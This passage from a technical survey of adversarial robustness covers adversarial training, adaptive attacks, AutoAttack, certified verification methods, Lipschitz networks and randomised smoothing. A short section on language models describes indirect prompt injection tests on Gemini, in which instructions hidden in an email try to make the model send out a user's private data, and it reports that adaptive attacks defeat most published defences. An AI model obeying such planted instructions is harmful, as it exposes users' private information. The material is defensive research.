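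The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but the human study had only three participants, all of them authors, and some of the images are hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels even before an attack. The attacks also targeted the network, not the people, so the human figure doesn't measure human robustness under attack. Still, the invalid images show a flaw in the definition of robustness, which requires the original label everywhere within the budget. At 8/255, a strong attack on a robust model can sometimes turn a picture of a horse into a picture of something else, and the model would then have to mislabel that picture to get a perfect score.

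### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report ordinary accuracy without giving an undefended model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models averaged 87.49%, which was 7.59 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design and 12.01 points below the best undefended model of any design. The first of these gaps was 8.52 points on ImageNet, at half the attack budget, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has similarly small images but 100 classes. About half of the matches between robust and undefended designs were approximate. With exact matches only, the gap was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and fell to 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

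The best robust models lose less ordinary accuracy, though the size of the loss depends on which undefended model they are compared with. The leading model's ordinary accuracy of 93.68% is 1.1 points below that of the undefended network in the table above, but that network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The gap to the best undefended model, at 99.50%, is 5.8 points. RobustBench also lists ensembles that combine a robust network with an accurate one. Two of them reach about 95.2% ordinary accuracy with a robust accuracy of 68% to 70%.

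The linear model from Balcan and colleagues suggests why robust models are less accurate on unperturbed data. In their data, one strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak features are each slightly informative. Together, the weak features can identify the label almost perfectly. But an attacker can reverse every one of them, so the robust classifier ignores them all and is right only with probability $p$. If real images are like this, a robust model has to ignore information that is useful when nobody is attacking.

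Whether losing 6 or 8 points of accuracy is too much depends on how likely an attack is. If attackers alter one image in a hundred, a model that loses 6 points on the other 99 will make more mistakes overall than an undefended one, so the defense is worthwhile only if errors under attack do much more harm. Adversarial training can also make membership inference easier.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

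A defence can stop a gradient attack without making the model more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. If a developer rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the network's input, so the input gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who finds them another way can use them.

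In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Where a step such as rounding blocked the gradient, they ran the defence as usual but replaced that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Zhang and colleagues list five of the masking defences on CIFAR-10, which kept between 0% and 15% robust accuracy, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

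Some cases of masking can be detected without a new attack. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The test used a one-step attack, which missed this solution.

After 2018, more researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but often badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from leading conferences, and most had been published with an adaptive evaluation. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the loss changes abruptly as the input changes. The attackers estimated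 the general slope of the loss from many nearby points and reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence to 0.16%.

This work produced no general recipe, because each attack exploited a weakness specific to one defence. Adaptive testing is therefore slow and depends on the tester's skill. The researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and they have the most reason to do it badly because a defence that fails their own test is hard to publish.

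### AutoAttack as a standard

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, replaces some of that skill with a fixed procedure. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on differences between scores, which still works when a network's scores are so extreme that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradient, so gradient masking alone doesn't stop it.

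In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the combined effect of the attacks on 50 test images, of which a robust model labelled 46 correctly. The first version of PGD fooled the model on 19 of these, and the second fooled it on one more. That left 26 of the 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack.

Switching to a different attack can lower measured robust accuracy more than adding steps to the same one. When Zhang and colleagues raised PGD from 20 steps to 1,000, the robust accuracy of their best TRADES model on CIFAR-10 fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. AutoAttack reduced it to 53.08%.

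Because a fixed test doesn't suit every defence, RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't solve an optimisation problem for each input. This excludes the randomised ensembles of the previous section. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, except for those with a proof of robustness.

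RobustBench invites adaptive attacks because defenses can be fitted to a fixed test, and it especially wants them when AutoAttack flags a result as doubtful. For example, when the developers of MeanSparse added it to the model from Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack then lowered it to 73.10%, below the original model's score, by replacing the new component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used earlier. Bunzel still ranks MeanSparse first because that comparison uses only the AutoAttack figures. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under attacks transferred from the network it was built on.

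Every robust accuracy figure is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. The figures for plain adversarial training have been more stable than most.

### Planted examples

An average over test images may hide a model's weakest points. Jung and Szyller look for them with canaries, training images that they deliberately mislabel. They pick images that a reference model could easily be made to misclassify, replace each label with that model's second-ranked class, and train a new model as usual. For each canary whose false label the new model has learned, they search for a perturbation within 8/255 that makes the model predict the true label.

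When canaries made up 1% of the training data, ordinary attacks on a model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues succeeded on 36.82% of the images it had classified correctly. The search for the true label succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries it had learned. For a model trained with TRADES, the figures were 38.65% and 64.29%.

These percentages measure different things. An ordinary attack makes a correct prediction wrong, while recovering a canary corrects a wrong prediction. Nearly all the other training images teach the model the true label for that kind of picture, so the canary probably lies in a small region where the model predicts the false label, surrounded by the correct class. Moving it out of that region should be easy, and a user would welcome the change. Under the definition of robustness at a point, the model fails on the canary even without a perturbation.

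The gap is also wider because Jung and Szyller chose images near the boundary, whereas the ordinary rate covers all correctly classified test images. When they planted random images with random wrong labels in a TRADES model, recovery fell to 52.27%, compared with 38.78% for ordinary attacks. This roughly halved the gap, although the model had learned only 17.60% of those canaries. The main result of 91.10% also counts only learned canaries. The model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues learned 67.40% of its canaries, so about 61% of all the images planted were recovered.

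The idea comes from tests of differential privacy, where planting a worst-case record is fair because the guarantee covers every record. Jung and Szyller acknowledge that robust accuracy is an average, with no guarantee for each image. Their result is good evidence that adversarial training can fit an unusual training image without protecting nearby images, but it does little to show that the true attack success rate is closer to 91% than to 37%. A fairer comparison would use attacks on correctly labelled images chosen with the same score.

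### Testing language models

Robustness tests on images use a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, a correct label, and a gradient to guide the search. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models offer none of these in a convenient form. An attacker can usually type anything, so the input has no natural limit. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to another model that makes its own mistakes. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't change a word slightly along a gradient, and people writing prompts by hand often do better than automatic methods. A failed automatic attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on language models could also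 produce little progress, since a decade of work hasn't solved the problem for small photographs.

Goals are easier to define in some applications. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the Gemini model reads for a user, such as an email. The attacker wants the model to send out the user's private information. Testers can check whether it did, much as they can check whether a label is wrong. Google runs automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini, and the attacks adapt to each defence.

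Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks often did much worse once attackers adapted. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences. Google got better results by fine-tuning Gemini on examples of the attacks, a form of adversarial training, but this made attacks harder without ending them. A more capable version of the model was not automatically safer, partly because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following the attacker's.

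## Certifying a network by computing bounds

Failed attacks can't prove that a network is robust, so a certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change to an input alters the network's prediction. The proof has to cover all the allowed changes at once, because there are too many to try one by one.

Most of these proofs work by computing bounds. Let $f_i(x)$ be the network's score for class $i$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The network is robust at $x$ if the margin

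$$z_i(\delta) = f_y(x+\delta) - f_i(x+\delta)$$

is positive for every wrong class $i$ and every $\delta$ within the perturbation budget. A verifier, which is a program that looks for such proofs, doesn't need the exact minimum of each margin. It only needs some positive number $\underline{z}_i$ that the margin can never fall below. If the best $\underline{z}_i$ it finds is negative, the result is inconclusive. There may be an adversarial example, or the bound may be too loose.

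Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test images for which the network is robust, and robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. Each pixel starts with an interval of radius $\epsilon$ around its true value. The intervals then pass through the layers, which alternate between weighted sums and an activation function, usually $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = \max(0, h)$.

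For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, intervals with centres $c$ and radii $r$ become

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The formula for the radius is the linear classifier's worst case again, in which all the contributions add up. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier can apply it to the two ends of each interval:

$$l = \max(0, c-r), \quad u = \max(0, c+r), \quad c' = \frac{l+u}{2}, \quad r' = \frac{u-l}{2}.$$

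The whole calculation costs about as much as classifying two images.

The computed bounds are sometimes exact. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives the example $2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs between $-1$ and 1. The sum lies between $-2$ and 2, the ReLU between 0 and 2, and the output between 0 and 2, which is its true range.

Now take a network with one input, $x = 0.5$, and treat its output as the margin:

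$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1.$$

The two ReLU terms cancel, so the true output is always 0.1 and no attack can succeed. With a budget of 0.1, $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and so does each ReLU. The centre of the output is $0.5 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1$, but the radius is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, because $|W|$ removes the minus sign. The interval runs from $-0.1$ to 0.3, so the proof fails. With a budget of 0.04, the radius is 0.08, the lower bound is 0.02 and the proof succeeds. The limit for this proof is a budget of 0.05.

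The bound is loose because the calculation allows the first ReLU to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, even though both depend on the same $x$ and are always equal. In large networks, many units depend on the same pixels, and Mao and colleagues note that the resulting error grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this error by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose the input $h$ to a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is positive, the ReLU returns $h$ unchanged, and if $u$ is negative, it returns 0. Otherwise, the ReLU lies between two lines:

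$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The verifier starts from the margin and works back towards the image. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a lower bound on the margin of the form $w \cdot x' + b$, where $x'$ is the perturbed image. Its minimum within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ around the original image $x$ is $w \cdot x + b - \epsilon\|w\|_1$.

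Because the bound is still a function of $x'$, terms that depend on the same pixel can cancel. In the example with a budget of 0.1, $x$ is always positive, so each ReLU equals $x$. The bound is then $x - x + 0.1 = 0.1$, which is exact.

With a budget of 0.6, $x$ lies between $-0.1$ and 1.1, and the lines no longer match the ReLU everywhere. The first ReLU is at least $\alpha x$ and the second is at most $0.917x + 0.092$, so the output is at least

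$$(\alpha - 0.917)\,x + 0.008.$$

Whether the proof succeeds now depends on the slope $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0$, the bound is $-1$. If $\alpha = 1$, it is 0, which is not quite enough for a proof. At $\alpha = 0.917$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.008, so the network is certified. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by following the gradient of the bound.

### Complete verification

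With a budget of 1, even the best slope gives a bound of $-0.275$, but the verifier can split the problem at $x = 0$. When $x$ is positive, both ReLUs return $x$ and the output is 0.1. When $x$ is negative, both return 0 and the output is again 0.1. The two proofs together cover every allowed input.

In branch and bound, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and creates a subproblem for each sign. It computes new bounds for both, discards any subproblem it can prove safe, and splits the rest again. Once every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the network is linear there and the verifier can solve the subproblem exactly. The method is therefore complete: given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. With $k$ undecided ReLUs there may be $2^k$ subproblems, so the running time depends on how early the bounds allow the verifier to discard them.

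The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds the choice of sign into the bound calculation and processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a recent addition that cuts away parts of a subproblem where no counterexample can exist.

No method is likely to be fast on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an allowed input that violates a given property is NP-complete, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. A network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, and for each clause $j$ let $t_j$ be the sum of its terms, here $a + b + (1-c)$. The network has two outputs:

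$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t_j), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big].$$

The output $y_2$ is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, $y_1$ equals 1 only if every clause is true. Deciding whether $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$ can occur together therefore solves 3-SAT, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Verification is NP-complete rather than harder because a proposed counterexample is easy to check.

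### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The field measures its progress at an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 verifiers competed in July 2026 on 3,618 instances involving 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

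Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give detailed results for the previous year. These are α,β-CROWN's on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
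| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier solved every instance for the largest network, VGG-16, and failed on more than a third for some of the smallest, though the properties being verified differed a great deal. VGG-16 had only 18 instances, and some of them let the attacker change just a single pixel. The transformer instances allowed changes of up to 1/255 in every value, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer and ResNet benchmarks, also left out instances that a basic version of CROWN could solve, so the unsolved shares are higher than they would be on randomly chosen images.

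Verification of small networks has become much faster. When the ACAS Xu properties were new, verifying them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Network size has increased less. VGG-16 was added to the competition in 2022 and was still the largest network there in 2026.

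Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2025 a verifier called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far more than the winner, and got the top score on that benchmark. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in checking the counterexamples, 19 of these proofs turned out to be false, and NNV's score fell to zero. For large networks, NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On another benchmark, two other verifiers reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the 50 instances, although every property was false by design.

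### Certified training

Verifiers do badly on networks trained without verification in mind. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 using ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. The network was 72.41% accurate under attack, but a complete verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

Certified training puts the bounds into the loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins, and it rises when any margin falls. Replacing each margin with its lower bound therefore gives a loss that is at least as high as the true worst case:

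$$L_{\text{cert}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{\delta} L \;\le\; L_{\text{cert}}.$$

Adversarial training minimizes $L_{\text{adv}}$, the loss at the perturbation that PGD finds, whereas certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Developers usually start certified training with a perturbation budget of zero and increase it gradually, because training with the full budget from the start is unstable.

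The one-input network shows how this can help. If each ReLU has a weight of $a$ instead of 1, the output is $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1$, which is still always 0.1, and the interval lower bound is $0.1 - 2a\epsilon$. Training lowers the certified loss by shrinking $a$, which tightens the bound without changing the function. Once $a$ is below 0.5, intervals can certify the network at a budget of 0.1.

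In a real network, large weights that partly cancel may be useful, so shrinking them reduces accuracy. With ordinary training, the network that Mao and colleagues used reached 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10. IBP training at 2/255 reduced this to 67.49%. The IBP-trained network's certified accuracy was 55.99%, and its accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried was 56.10%. The verifier therefore certified nearly every input on which the network was robust, and the remaining errors came from the network rather than the verifier.

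### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Several groups found that training with linear relaxations often gave worse networks than training with intervals, even though the tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. Mao and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. With tighter bounds, the loss can be a less smooth function of the weights, and it can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly. Both problems make the loss harder to minimize with gradient descent.

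CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the hidden layers and uses CROWN only for the final output, so its bounds are tighter than IBP's. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, its certified accuracy was 57.11% at 2/255, about a point higher than IBP's, but at 8/255 it was 2.7 points lower. Looser bounds are therefore not always better, and whether they help seems to depend on the perturbation budget.

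More recent methods combine certified and adversarial losses. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation, then computes interval bounds for a small box around it instead of the full range of allowed inputs. TAPS applies intervals to the first part of the network and PGD to the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel. MTL-IBP is the simplest:

$$L = (1-t)\,L_{\text{adv}} + t\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

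where $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the certified loss with interval bounds and $t$ is a number between 0 and 1.

These losses may be lower than the true worst case, so a low value during training doesn't prove that the network is robust. This is acceptable because a complete verifier checks the network after training. The mixed losses constrain the weights less, which leaves the bounds looser, but the verifier can compensate for some of this. At 2/255, MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy to 64.41% and ordinary accuracy to 78.82%, both well above IBP's results. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened to 3.3 points, made up of images that withstood the attack but that the verifier could not certify.

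### Comparing the methods fairly

Papers on certified training often copied results for competing methods from earlier publications, although the training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, fixed errors in how some implementations normalised the data inside the network, and tuned each method systematically. Nearly all the methods improved, and the older ones often improved most. The published gap in certified accuracy between IBP and MTL-IBP shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255, and from 0.5 points to 0.1 at 8/255.

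Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that this comparison still picks one version of each method. Every method has settings that exchange ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so one version may look better merely because its developers preferred a different balance. They ran an automatic search over 300 combinations of settings for each method and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures. For each result from Mao and colleagues, they then chose a comparable version of their own. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10:

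| Method | Mao and colleagues, 2/255 | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2/255 | Mao and colleagues, 8/255 | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

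CROWN-IBP at 2/255 changed the most, gaining almost 9 points of ordinary accuracy and 4 of certified accuracy. It now clearly beats IBP at that budget, which weakens the case that tighter bounds harm training. The older result was partly due to poor tuning. In particular, recent work had dropped a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, and restoring it helped.

At 8/255, the four methods perform similarly, and each is the best choice for some balance of the two accuracies. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled. IBP dates from 2018, and no later method has raised certified accuracy at 8/255 by more than a fraction of a point on this network.

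Some of the gains in certified accuracy may come from a change of verifier rather than from better networks, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos used α,β-CROWN while Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB. The change of verifier can't explain the gains in ordinary accuracy. Both groups also tuned their settings on the test images, which is common in this area and inflates results. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos repeated the search at 2/255 with separate images for tuning, every method did worse.

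The comparisons also take a long time. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions.

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved, rather than only tested with attacks, lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly at 8/255. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 35.93% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 35.41% that MTL-IBP could certify. But its accuracy on unaltered images was 78.71%, 24 points higher than the 54.28% for MTL-IBP. Much larger adversarially trained networks do far better on both measures, with a robust accuracy above 73%, but nobody has proved that they are robust.

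### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Instead of analysing a finished network, a developer can build one whose output can't change quickly. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le K\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Suppose the network chooses between two classes by the sign of $f(x)$. To change the prediction, a perturbation must move the score by at least $|f(x)|$, so its length must be at least $|f(x)|/K$. This bound is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same.

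With more classes, the attacker has to close the gap between the top score and another one. If the full list of scores moves by at most $K\|\delta\|_2$, the difference between two of them moves by at most $\sqrt{2}\,K\|\delta\|_2$. This worst case occurs when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

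With $K = 1$, a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.1414, just above 36/255, a standard $\ell_2$ budget for these networks. The calculation uses only the scores, so certifying an image takes no longer than classifying it.

A small $K$ is hard to find. The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so 32 layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 21. The network's true constant may be much lower, because one layer may shrink the change that the previous layer amplifies most. In the one-input network, each of the two layers has a constant of $\sqrt{2}$, so $K = 2$ and the radius is $0.1/2 = 0.05$. Intervals give the same limit, although the network's true constant is zero.

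The product is a tight bound if every layer preserves lengths exactly. Orthogonal matrices do this, since they only rotate or reflect a vector. Earlier networks of this type obtained orthogonal matrices by converting ordinary ones at each step, which is slow. Most of these networks had 32 million parameters or fewer.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LIPNEXT*, made the approach work for much larger networks. Their design, LipNeXt, starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only by small rotations:

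$$X \leftarrow X \exp(\Delta), \qquad \Delta^\top = -\Delta.$$

When $\Delta$ is small, a few terms of the series $I + \Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^2 + \dots$ approximate the exponential well, so each update takes little compute. Because the small errors accumulate, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels in most image networks. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves lengths only if it shifts the whole image and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing.

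Their results, in per cent, for several $\ell_2$ budgets were:

| Dataset | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
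| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Without synthetic images, quadrupling the size of the CIFAR-10 network caused overfitting, which lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. With synthetic images, the largest network beat the best earlier one, which had 68 million parameters, by 5.5 points in ordinary accuracy but only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at a budget of 108/255.

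These budgets are $\ell_2$ distances, while the 2/255 of certified training is an $\ell_\infty$ distance, so the numbers can't be compared directly. An $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 lets the attacker move one colour value by 36 steps of 1/255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step. If no value moves by more than $e$, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is at most $e\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4\,e$. A certificate for an $\ell_2$ distance of 108/255 therefore also covers every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 1.95/255.

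By this reasoning, LipNeXt certifies at least 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at almost 2/255, and its ordinary accuracy is 92.7%. The best certified training methods certify about 64.5%, but their ordinary accuracy is only around 80%. LipNeXt used far more parameters and extra training images, so this doesn't show which approach is better in itself. It does suggest that certification at small budgets need not cause this loss of ordinary accuracy. For 8/255, the same conversion would need an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.74, four times the largest in the table.

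Lipschitz networks had long performed poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained versions of LipNeXt on it with one and two billion parameters, using separate networks for each $\ell_2$ budget. At a budget of 1, which is common in work on randomised smoothing, the larger network had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters.

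In a separate experiment on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped only up to a depth of 64. On the full dataset at a budget of 36/255, however, size mattered less. The two-billion-parameter network reached a certified accuracy of 41.2%, while an earlier 86-million-parameter network that used synthetic training images had already reached 40.7%.

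## Certifying a classifier by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If that label's lead is large enough, no small change to the image can alter the result. This holds whatever the network's internal structure, because the method uses only the network's answers, whereas bound calculations have to track values through every layer.

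An early version, PixelDP, based its guarantee on differential privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the stronger guarantee that researchers now use.

### From votes to a radius

Any classifier $f$ can serve as the base. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

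$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The notation means that every pixel value gets its own random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

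changes the prediction of $g$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into a value of $t$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 3/255.

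Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate, $A$.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for $A$. The copies must be new because a label may have led the small sample by luck.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The usual error rate is $\alpha = 0.001$.
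4. If the bound is above ½, assume that all the remaining votes go to one rival, and report the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise, abstain.

If $A$ gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. Unlike an interval bound, the result can be wrong, with a small probability of at most $\alpha$ for each image. This caveat applies to all the certified accuracies in this section.

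The assumption in step 4 is harmless when there is a single strong rival, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical, but it fails when the votes are scattered. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the shortcut cannot certify any radius if $p_A$ is below ½, while the full formula still can. With top two vote shares of 0.4 and 0.1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.26.

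### Why the radius is valid

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about deciding which of two distributions an observation came from. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the image $x$, the noisy copies are centred on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. The proof assumes only that $f$ gives label $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, so it has to cover the worst classifier for which this is true.

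That classifier gives label $A$ to a region containing a share $p_A$ of the original copies and as few as possible of the shifted ones. According to the lemma, the way to build this region is to include the points $z$ where the density of shifted copies is lowest relative to the density of original ones. For two bell curves with the same $\sigma$, this ratio is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

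It depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, which means that the worst base classifier is linear. The attack moves the centre of the noise $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations towards that boundary, so $A$ keeps a share of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

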